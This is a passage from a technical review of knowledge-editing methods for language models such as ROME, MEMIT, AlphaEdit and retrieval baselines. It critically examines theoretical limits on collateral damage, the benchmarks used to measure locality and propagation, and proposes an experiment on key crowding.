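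*Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) gives one condition under which the square root is right. It proves that if the wanted changes of two rank-one edits, δ₁ and δ₂, are perpendicular, then their weight changes are too. The shifts they cause in any third fact are then also perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. Real edits probably meet this condition only in part. The paper proposes choosing the new values so that they interfere less, which would bring edits closer to the figures in the table.

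The floor applies only to the total disturbance, so an editor can protect some facts completely by disturbing others more, as AlphaEdit does. A shift of 17% of δ also doesn't mean that 17% of answers change. The shift points in the direction of δ, so an edit from Seattle to Paris mostly puts at risk facts for which one of those two answers is a serious candidate.

### A ceiling of 13 edits

The strictest claim comes from Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong. Its theorem assumes that a layer stores n features in d dimensions, with n larger than d, and that the dot product of any two keys is at most c/√d. An edit that changes one feature exactly must then disturb the others by an average of at least

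(c/√d) · ‖δ‖ · (1 − d/n)

Guo describes this result as showing that perfect locality and perfect generalisation can't be combined. But the proof only requires the edit to work on its own key, so it doesn't cover generalisation to paraphrases.

The argument starts with the smallest weight change that makes the edit, then adds a correction to reduce the disturbance elsewhere. A correction that leaves the edit intact has d − 1 free numbers in each row and n − 1 facts to protect, so it can't protect them all. This reasoning is sound, and the same shortage of free numbers produces the least-squares floor. The constant is less certain, because the proof treats c/√d as a minimum overlap although the theorem assumes it is a maximum.

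For Llama-2 7B, the thesis uses d = 4,096, c = 1.10 and 2.1 features per dimension. With these values, one edit disturbs the average feature by 0.9% of δ. With the same d and n, least squares gives a similar typical shift of 1.1% for a single edit.

The ceiling comes from adding edits up. Guo sets a tolerance of τ = 0.1 for the accumulated disturbance and an average edit size of η = 0.87, and calculates

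K\* = τ√d / (cη(1 − d/n)) ≈ 12.8

After about 13 ROME edits, on this account, locality degrades uncontrollably and the user should retrain the model. The thesis tests this on Llama-2 7B by measuring how many of 5,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, survive. These are the results, in per cent:

| Edits | ROME, edits that work | ROME, facts retained | MEMIT, edits that work | MEMIT, facts retained |
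|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| 5 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| 10 | 94.3 | 90.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| 15 | 90.7 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
| 25 | 84.9 | 74.3 | 89.2 | 83.7 |
| 50 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 84.1 | 72.9 |

ROME's retention falls below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, close to the prediction. The thesis reports similar agreement for five other models, from GPT-2 Small (4.7 predicted, 5 observed) to Mistral 7B (13.6 predicted, 14 observed).

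There are several reasons to doubt that this is a law about weight edits. The first is that the formula for K\* adds up the edits linearly, which doesn't match the proof. In the proof, the variance of the disturbance grows in proportion to the number of edits, so the disturbance's typical size should grow with the square root of that number. With the proof's variance and the same edit size, Llama-2 would reach the tolerance after about 85 edits.

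The formula also uses the wrong width, 4,096, which is the length of Llama-2's hidden state. ROME's keys are the activations inside the MLP, which have 11,008 entries. At 2.1 features per dimension, the larger width would raise the ceiling from 13 to 21. If the number of features stayed at about 8,600, there would be fewer features than dimensions, and the theorem would no longer imply any unavoidable damage. The agreement across models doesn't show which width is right, because the MLP in GPT-2 and Pythia is always four times as wide as the hidden state, so both widths predict the same growth with model size.

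The fit to Llama-2 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Guo calibrated the tolerance τ on TriviaQA retention. Values of τ between 0.05 and 0.15 would give ceilings from 6 to 19.

MEMIT provides a more independent test, and the formula predicts its results poorly. The thesis counts MEMIT as editing three layers and so predicts a ceiling three times as high, at 38 edits. It reports an observed ceiling of 25, but in its own results MEMIT's retention is barely above 90% at 15 edits and has fallen to 83.7% at 25.

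The limit also depends on the method. When each ROME update has rank 10 instead of rank one, the ceiling in the thesis is 89 edits. Later editors handle many more edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) tracks Llama 3 8B through 2,000 editing steps and shows that taking earlier edits into account keeps the accumulated weight change smaller. AlphaEdit with norm-anchor scaling made more than 20,000 edits without the model collapsing. These models still lost neighbouring facts, so the results don't refute the floor on damage, but they do show that 13 edits is not a general limit.

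Guo is more cautious in a note on the theorem's limits, which describes K\* as a design guideline that some sequences of edits will exceed harmlessly. The losses in the table are real, but the unavoidable shift is far too small to explain losing 42% of facts after 50 edits. With 11,008 dimensions, that shift is at most 7% of δ for a typical fact after 50 edits. ROME itself probably causes most of the loss.

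### Whether a least-squares edit can isolate its target

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that even a single edit causes interference that no least-squares method can avoid. Their example is an edit to LLaMA that changes the basketball player Klay Thompson's team. The edit had a perfect locality score, but the edited model also generated text saying that Thompson's teammate Steph Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors.

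The theory divides the space of keys into directions the edit should act on and directions it should leave alone. If the weight change is UVᵀ, the output for a protected key z changes by U(Vᵀz), which is at most ‖U‖ times ‖Vᵀz‖. *AnyEdit++* (2026), a method for editing long texts in chunks, has a similar limit, with interference between chunks at most the sum of the overlaps between their keys. Because both results are upper limits, we can use them to keep interference small by choosing keys that overlap less, but they don't imply that any of it is unavoidable.

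Gu and colleagues add a penalty for disturbing protected facts to the editing objective, then ask when the gradients of the edit and the penalty can cancel. The edit's gradient has the form (W′k\* − v\*)k\*ᵀ, where k\* is the edited key, v\* its new value and W′ the edited matrix. They write the penalty's gradient as a sum of terms (W′kᵢ)kᵢᵀ over the protected keys kᵢ. They argue that the two gradients can cancel only if the protected keys are parallel to k\*, which almost never happens in a space with thousands of dimensions.

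This conclusion is too strong. In the two-key example, the keys are 53° apart, yet ROME's formula changes one fact exactly without moving the other. The penalty wrongly counts the whole output W′kᵢ as damage, when it should count only the change from the original, (W′ − W)kᵢ. With that correction, both gradients are zero whenever the edit is exact and the protected facts don't move, which is possible as long as k\* isn't a linear combination of the protected keys. Crowding is therefore what prevents perfect isolation, and the leverage score measures how far an edit falls short of it.

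Their experiment has the same difficulty. They applied ROME to LLaMA-2 7B with a penalty that protected five randomly chosen entities. As the penalty grew, the search for an edit lengthened from 21 steps to 371, and at the strongest settings it didn't finish within 1,000. But five keys span at most five of the 11,008 dimensions, so lack of room can't be the reason. The theory also treats the vector that ROME searches for as the edit's input direction, when it is actually the new output. If the penalty acted on that vector, the slowdown is little evidence of overlap between keys.

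Appendix results in the same paper give a better reason to worry about AlphaEdit. In the five layers examined, a matrix with 14,336 rows and columns had a rank between 14,293 and 14,326. The paper sometimes describes this matrix as the protected keys and sometimes as the projection. If it holds the protected keys, only 10 to 43 directions are free, and AlphaEdit can make useful edits only because its cutoff also treats directions with small eigenvalues as free. If it is the projection, it blocks only 10 to 43 directions. Either way, AlphaEdit's protection is much looser than its equations suggest.

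### Uncertainty after a single edit

To find damage that standard scores miss, Gu and colleagues asked about each fact in six wordings and sampled five answers to each. They turned the answers into vectors and measured two distances: how far answers to the same wording spread out, and how far apart the averages for different wordings were. The mean of the two is the model's uncertainty. These are the increases after editing LLaMA3-8B, in per cent, on three datasets:

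| Method | zsRE | Recent Wikidata facts | Counterfactual Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44 | 58 | 47 |
| MEMIT | 42 | 55 | 50 |
| AlphaEdit | 31 | 49 | 24 |
| Fine-tuning | 57 | 84 | 26 |
| IKE | 40 | 79 | 16 |

Uncertainty rose in every test, on this model and on two others. But it rose about as much with IKE, which puts examples of the new fact in the prompt and doesn't change any weights, as with the other methods. The measure therefore can't separate damage to stored facts from the effect of giving a model information that contradicts what it learned. Most of the questions also concern the edited fact, so this is closer to a test of generalisation than of locality.

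In a small human evaluation, people scored answers to 20 edited questions and related ones from 0 to 5. Scores on the related questions fell by an average of 0.45 points with AlphaEdit, 0.58 with ROME and 0.73 with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's locality on the same edits was 96%, but the usual locality test checks little more than the first token of an answer, so it can miss a wrong statement that follows. Uncertainty rose most with ROME, while human scores fell most with MEMIT, so uncertainty is at best a rough guide to the harm that people see.

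### Keys that are already nearly perpendicular

Liu and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that keys are already nearly perpendicular, so an editor doesn't need C to keep edits from interfering with each other and can replace it with the identity matrix. The keys of different subjects have an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found that C makes edits harder to use. They edited several facts about one subject at once and then asked about them in other forms, such as a question preceded by instructions. Rewording changed the key little, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the original. But C is small along directions that keys seldom use, so its inverse magnifies any difference along them. In Qwen, a change of wording moved the edit's output by 26.1 on average with C and by 17.4 with the identity matrix in place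 of C.

Whether this matters depends on how much disturbance the new answer can withstand. For a single edited fact, the answer did not change under random noise of length up to 92.9. When one value had to work for several facts about the subject, the limit was only 23.3, which was below the shift with C but above the shift without it. Llama showed the same pattern, except that its shift without C, 2.2, still exceeded the limit of 1.7. The full method, RoSE, also searches for the new value using several wordings, which raises the limit.

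With RoSE, 86.7% of edits to Qwen worked when users asked with instructions, compared with 75.5% for the best rival. On ordinary prompts, its locality was 71.9%, against 72.0% and 72.8% for two methods that use C, so removing C barely reduced locality in this test.

That doesn't make C redundant in general. With the identity matrix and keys of equal length, p is the cosine similarity, so the typical overlap in Qwen is at least 4%. This is about five times the highest typical shift that the floor requires in a layer of GPT-J's width. The difference is hard to notice over a few edits, but over 1,000 unrelated edits an overlap of 4% would move a typical fact by more than δ, while the floor is around a quarter of δ. Liu and colleagues tested at most 40 edits in sequence, and the overall score on Llama had already dropped from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

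Some pairs of keys are also much more similar than the average, and these are most at risk. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. After an edit to make the model answer that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also answered that he released the iPhone 11, with or without C. Hu and colleagues found their evidence of superposition only after whitening the keys, so that evidence is consistent with the raw keys being nearly perpendicular.

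The contents of C may matter more than whether an editor uses it. *Moir* (2026) reports that a long series of CounterFact edits severely eroded OLMo-2-Instruct's specialised knowledge, whichever form of protection the editor used. Editors usually estimate C from Wikipedia, which represents such knowledge poorly. *Moir* proposes estimating it from text the model generates itself. The floor assumes a C that covers every stored key, and no editor has one, so real edits do more damage than the floor even when their formula is optimal.

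### What the floor assumes

The derivation assumes an exact edit to one layer that changes only the layer's output matrix. An editor can do less damage by relaxing any of these assumptions.

A model can answer correctly without storing exact values. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, count a fact as stored if the MLP's output matches the right value better than any other. The fact's margin is the difference between that match and the next best. They prove that an MLP's output for any key k is a weighted sum of all the outputs it stores, in which fact j has the weight kⱼᵀC⁻¹k. The same product appears in the overlap coefficient, so the overlap that spreads an edit is present before anyone edits the model. Each fact's weight in its own output is its leverage score, which averages only a half when there are twice as many facts as dimensions.

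By this looser standard, an MLP can hold far more facts than its keys have dimensions. Garcia and colleagues construct one that stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best rate possible. For keys and values in random directions, its smallest margin is at least

1 − c√(F log F / (md))

where m is the number of hidden units, d is here the length of the MLP's input, and c is a constant. If c were 1, a layer of GPT-J's size could hold roughly four million facts before this guarantee ran out.

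Such a full memory would be fragile. In a small transformer with 2,048 facts, the MLP could recall every fact as soon as all the margins were above zero, but the whole model answered reliably only once the margins were clearly larger. This is because attention gives the MLP slightly inaccurate keys, and the margins must be large enough to tolerate the error. A usable model therefore has spare margin, which edits gradually use up.

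The floor is only a fraction of δ, so an editor can also lower it by making δ smaller. Gu and colleagues tightened a cap in the search settings, which cut the average length of the vector that the search produces from 2.76 to 0.51 for a single ROME edit, and from 23.2 to 6.9 for MEMIT. A shorter vector reduces collateral damage in proportion, as long as the new answer is still the most probable one.

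Spreading an edit over several layers can also help. If five layers each supply a fifth of δ and their overlaps are unrelated, the typical shift after 1,000 edits falls by a factor of √5, from 17% to about 8%. But facts that overlap in one layer probably tend to overlap in the next, which may be one reason MEMIT fell short of Guo's prediction.

The minimum damage no longer applies when an edit changes more than the output matrix. A gate, for example, switches the edit off for other keys. Garcia and colleagues instead replace the old MLP with a new one trained on the corrected list of facts. They tested this on a one-layer transformer that had learned which author wrote which book. After they changed 10% of the facts, the new MLP scored 0.999 on a combined measure of efficacy, generalisation and locality, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit. The model's perplexity on the rest of the text rose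 by only 2%.

This minimum damage applies to small corrections to an existing matrix. A network of the same size can hold the corrected facts with almost no damage, but the replacement MLP learned from a complete list of what the old one stored, and nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model.

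## Whether low reported damage survives harder tests

In theory, an editor could make a moderate number of edits with almost no damage to the rest of the model. Several newer editors have locality scores close to those of an unedited model, but researchers disagree about whether these editors do little damage or the tests are too easy to reveal it.

### What the usual score leaves out

Most locality prompts, like the edits, are short questions about one subject with short answers, so CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are good at finding damage to similar facts. But a model could lose its ability to do arithmetic or write code without any change in its score on these prompts.

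The way researchers score answers can also hide damage. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point to teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens at each step of an answer instead of its own. The evaluation then cuts the answer off at the correct length and counts the share of matching tokens. An edited model that gets each token of a five-token answer right 90% of the time scores 90% with teacher forcing. If it has to write the whole answer alone, and one wrong token makes the answer wrong, it succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

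Yang and colleagues built a more realistic test from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions. They put an instruction before each question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. Single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded 38.5% of the time on average across six methods, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. Much of the drop came from what the models wrote after the correct answer. One edited model correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then added that the day ended at noon on April 2nd.

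Locality also looked worse under this scoring. After 1,000 edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B, WISE's locality was 74% with the usual scoring and 10% with the realistic scoring. Average locality across all editing methods and models was 21%, mostly because GRACE scored 100%. The other methods averaged 3% to 5%, depending on the model. GRACE corrected only about 2% of the answers it was supposed to change.

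The test included r-ROME, the repaired version of ROME, which ended with almost no locality. Its locality was nearly as low under the usual, more lenient scoring, at 2% to 5%, so lenient scoring can't explain why r-ROME looked much better on GPT-J. The choice of model may matter, and so may the neighbourhood score used in the GPT-J tests, on which random guessing scores 50%.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

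Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models take account of the rest of the sentence. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They tested nine editors from the same family as MEMIT, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. These are the percentages of CounterFact prompts that Llama 3 8B completed with the edit's target answer:

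| Editor | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| PRUNE | 97.8 | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| RECT | 98.4 | 69.2 | 81.0 |

As the last column shows, after researchers edited the model to say that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, the model usually answered that it *is* English.

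This happens partly because these editors take their key from the subject's name, so the edited layer returns the same value whether "is" or "is not" follows. Later layers would have to apply the negation, and the search for the new value does nothing to encourage that.

Liu and colleagues compare such edits to adversarial attacks, which force an output through shortcuts, and say that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets. That claim is too strong, because on one dataset Llama 3 gave the target answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, compared with 65% to 78% of ordinary ones. The main results also lack a comparison with unedited models. An unedited model that handles negation poorly might also complete the negated sentence with its stored answer.

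In their second test, the model judges whether a statement of the new fact is true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of ordinary CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Guessing would give about 50%. Since the right answer is always "true", these scores mean that the edited models mostly rejected the new facts. This fits the finding by Holmov and colleagues that edits suppress an old fact without erasing it.

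Both tests show that these edits tie an answer to a subject more than to a particular statement about it, which would also damage the model's knowledge of other facts about that subject. Neither test measures damage to unrelated facts.

### Mathematics and code

Detecting harm to abilities distant from the edit requires a different kind of test. *Moir* cites experiments by Lin and colleagues in which sequential MEMIT edits reduced a model's mathematical problem-solving to zero. It also cites work by Chhetri and colleagues in which editing models specialised for code lowered the share of syntactically valid programs by up to 86 percentage points.

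The *Moir* experiments applied MEMIT and AlphaEdit to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With the usual key covariance from Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B's MMLU scores stayed close to the original model's, but its scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) collapsed. After 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits, the model solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems.

*Moir* instead prompts the model with one random token, lets it generate text freely, and collects the keys from that text. Starting from the beginning-of-text token works less well because the model then mostly produces chat replies that begin with words such as "Certainly!". Starting from several random tokens also works less well, probably because the resulting text is unlike what the model normally writes.

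With this change, Qwen3-8B still solved 56.6% of the problems after the same 5,000 edits. After 20,000 edits in batches, it solved 79.9%, compared with 10.9% when the protected keys came from Wikipedia. The edits worked about as well as before. Since the editor and its formula were the same, most of the loss came from the choice of keys to protect. This is strong evidence that faulty methods cause much of the damage. It also shows that the model had room for both the edits and the arithmetic.

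*Moir* acknowledges that a low score could mean the model has lost the expected answer format rather than the ability to reason. Either loss would affect someone using the model in much the same way.

The number of edits matters too. Ren and colleagues made 100 AlphaEdit edits to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell only from 53.5% to 53.1%. The same number of ROME edits reduced the average to zero. AlphaEdit's result is good, but 100 edits may be too few to reveal damage that appears after thousands.

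### A retrieval baseline

Ren and colleagues also compared editors with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which changes no weights. SCR stores new facts as text, finds the ones relevant to a question and puts them in the original model's prompt.

They applied the whole zsRE dataset to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one edit after another. The model wrote its answers freely and a larger model judged them. In a check of 250 judgements, people agreed with 96%. These are the results, in per cent:

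| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

Locality here is the share of unrelated questions answered correctly. The unedited model scored only 14.3%, so AlphaEdit lost about two-fifths of the model's correct answers. A stricter test measured how many answers to unrelated questions stayed identical, token for token, after sequential editing. GRACE kept 100% of them unchanged, WISE 67%, SCR 46% and AlphaEdit 1.3%, although an answer's wording can change without the model losing the fact.

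AlphaEdit's results also depended heavily on its settings. Raising one coefficient from 1 to 10 increased efficacy after sequential editing from 37% to 67% but lowered efficacy on single edits from 87% to 65%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral 7B, sequential editing failed almost completely at both values.

Retrieval can also cause collateral damage, presumably when it puts an irrelevant fact in the prompt. On a dataset of false Wikidata facts, SCR lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's locality from 29.7% to 11.6%, while GRACE lowered it only to 24.7%. SCR also took about twice as long as AlphaEdit to answer a question, but it added a fact almost instantly, while AlphaEdit took 14 seconds.

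In another experiment, models that already contained the edits also received SCR's retrieved facts. After 10 AlphaEdit edits, the edited model answered 43.6% of questions about the consequences of the new facts, compared with 47.9% for the unedited model with the same retrieval system. After 1,000 edits, the figures were 29.5% and 46.3%. So the edits had made the model worse at using information in its prompt. The edited model may have given the new answer to every question about the subject, including questions that needed a different one.

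### Directions that hidden states rarely use

Ren and colleagues propose that the damage occurs because hidden states hardly vary along some directions, so even a small edit can be large compared with the usual variation there. They call this the dimensional collapse hypothesis.

They collect n hidden states and find a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σₖ that measures how strongly the states vary along it. A typical state has size σₖ/√n along direction k. If an edit moves a state by cₖ in that direction, the relative change is

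Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the singular values range from 537.5 down to about 0.000007. With 100,000 states, the typical size is 1.7 along the strongest direction and about 0.00000002 along the weakest. A shift of 0.000001 is negligible along the strongest direction but more than 40 times the typical size along the weakest.

The formula is correct, but a large relative change need not affect the model's answers, because later layers may not use a direction that normally carries almost no signal. Ren and colleagues accept this and describe a large Rₖ as a structural risk. They also found that locality tended to be lower when the typical Rₖ was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.91 for ROME and −0.73 for MEMIT. But these correlations could arise because both quantities change as edits accumulate. For AlphaEdit the correlation was 0.03, even though AlphaEdit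 also damaged locality.

After a single edit, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME all appeared to move the hidden states in layer 30 by an average of 9.00 and a maximum of 23.10. Three different weight changes are unlikely to produce identical figures, so the measurement probably captured something other than the edits. "Collapse" is also a strong word for layer 20, which effectively uses 3,258 of its 4,096 dimensions by Ren and colleagues' own measure.

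### Can edits propagate?

The harder tests suggest that many edits are shallow, but *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have been testing for propagation in the wrong place. The usual test gives a model an unfinished sentence that requires two facts and checks whether it immediately produces the final answer. But an edit specifies only what should follow one prompt. Infinitely many models could satisfy it and still give different answers about every consequence, so a successful edit doesn't guarantee correct answers to other prompts.

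Ye and colleagues instead asked two-step questions in an ordinary chat, where the model could work through the steps. A language model scored the answers for agreement with the new facts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 out of 100 before editing, 65.8 after ROME and 60.8 after MEMIT. After ROME, 56.7% of answers got full marks and 24.2% got none. In 81% of the correct answers, the model worked through the steps in order.

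A shallow edit can be enough in this setting because it only has to change the first step of the reasoning. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris can name the tower's country by first writing "Paris" and then using its ordinary knowledge that Paris is in France.

Reasoning can also undo an edit. Ren and colleagues describe an edit that changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to Dagobert. The reasoning model began with "Dagobert", then rejected that answer and named Clovis I, which was also wrong.

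Ye and colleagues' results show that poor propagation in earlier tests was not a fixed limit of editing, but they don't show that the damage has gone. On questions about a different property of the edited subject, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the newly inserted answer above the correct one in 67% of cases after ROME and 75% after MEMIT, compared with 6% before editing.

Some of that damage comes from a setting that later editing methods inherited from ROME. The search for the new value uses a high learning rate of 0.5, which pushes the subject's hidden state far outside its normal range. When Ye and colleagues lowered MEMIT's rate to 0.01 on Llama 3.1 8B, it did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints meant to prevent the same problem.

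### Low damage and shallow edits

An editor that did nothing would have perfect locality, so a high locality score means little unless the edits also work. GRACE comes close to this extreme, since its propagation score in the zsRE test was slightly below the unedited model's. AlphaEdit's edits worked on more than half of the paraphrases, but propagation rose only from 3.7% to 8.6%.

But edits can cause little damage without being shallow. In the same test, SCR scored highest on both locality and propagation. The lower learning rate in MEMIT also reduced unwanted answers without making the edits less successful. *Moir* reduced damage with little loss of edit success, but it measured success on CounterFact, so it doesn't show whether the edits propagate. RippleEdits tests both propagation and damage, which makes it better suited to this question than a locality score alone.

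The newer repairs still need the same scrutiny. These are the editors that each study included:

| Study | Repaired weight editors | Modules and retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | r-ROME | GRACE, WISE |
| Liu and colleagues | AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and others | none |
| *Moir* | AlphaEdit | none |
| Ren and colleagues | AlphaEdit, RECT | GRACE, WISE, SCR |
| Ye and colleagues | MEMIT with a lower learning rate, MEMIT-LTI | none |

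None of them tested NAS, MOSE, SUIT or MEMOIR. The failures are therefore evidence against AlphaEdit and older editors, but they don't show how well the newest ones would do. The uncertainty tests described earlier don't settle this either, because uncertainty also rises when a prompt supplies the new fact.

### An experiment on crowding

Testing more editors would show which ones do less harm, but not how much of the remaining harm comes from crowded storage. To measure that share, researchers could make the same edits to models that differ only in how crowded their keys are.

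Researchers could train several small transformers of the same width on the same invented facts, with one fact per subject. A fixed projection before each MLP output matrix would limit how many directions the keys can use. Suppose there are 2,000 facts and each key has 4,000 entries. The keys could use all 4,000 directions in one model, 1,000 in another and 500 in a third. By the least-squares formula, the minimum total disturbance from one edit could be zero in the first model, but would average at least ‖δ‖² in the second and 3‖δ‖² in the third. For a fair comparison, all three models would have to recall the facts equally well before editing.

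The researchers would then make the same edits with several editors. They would keep only the edits for which δ had the same length in every edited model and the new answer led the old one by a similar margin, on both the original prompt and paraphrases. To measure the damage, they would test each model's free-form answers on neighbouring facts, distant facts and a separate skill such as arithmetic.

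If crowded storage causes most of the damage, every editor should do more harm in the more crowded models, especially to facts with a high overlap coefficient. If the editing methods cause most of it, editors should differ widely in every model, and the best one should do little harm even in the most crowded model. The length-matched comparison of near and distant answers described earlier would test the deformation account on the same models. The researchers could also subtract the least-squares minimum from the disturbance they measured in each layer to estimate how much each editor adds to the damage that storage makes unavoidable.
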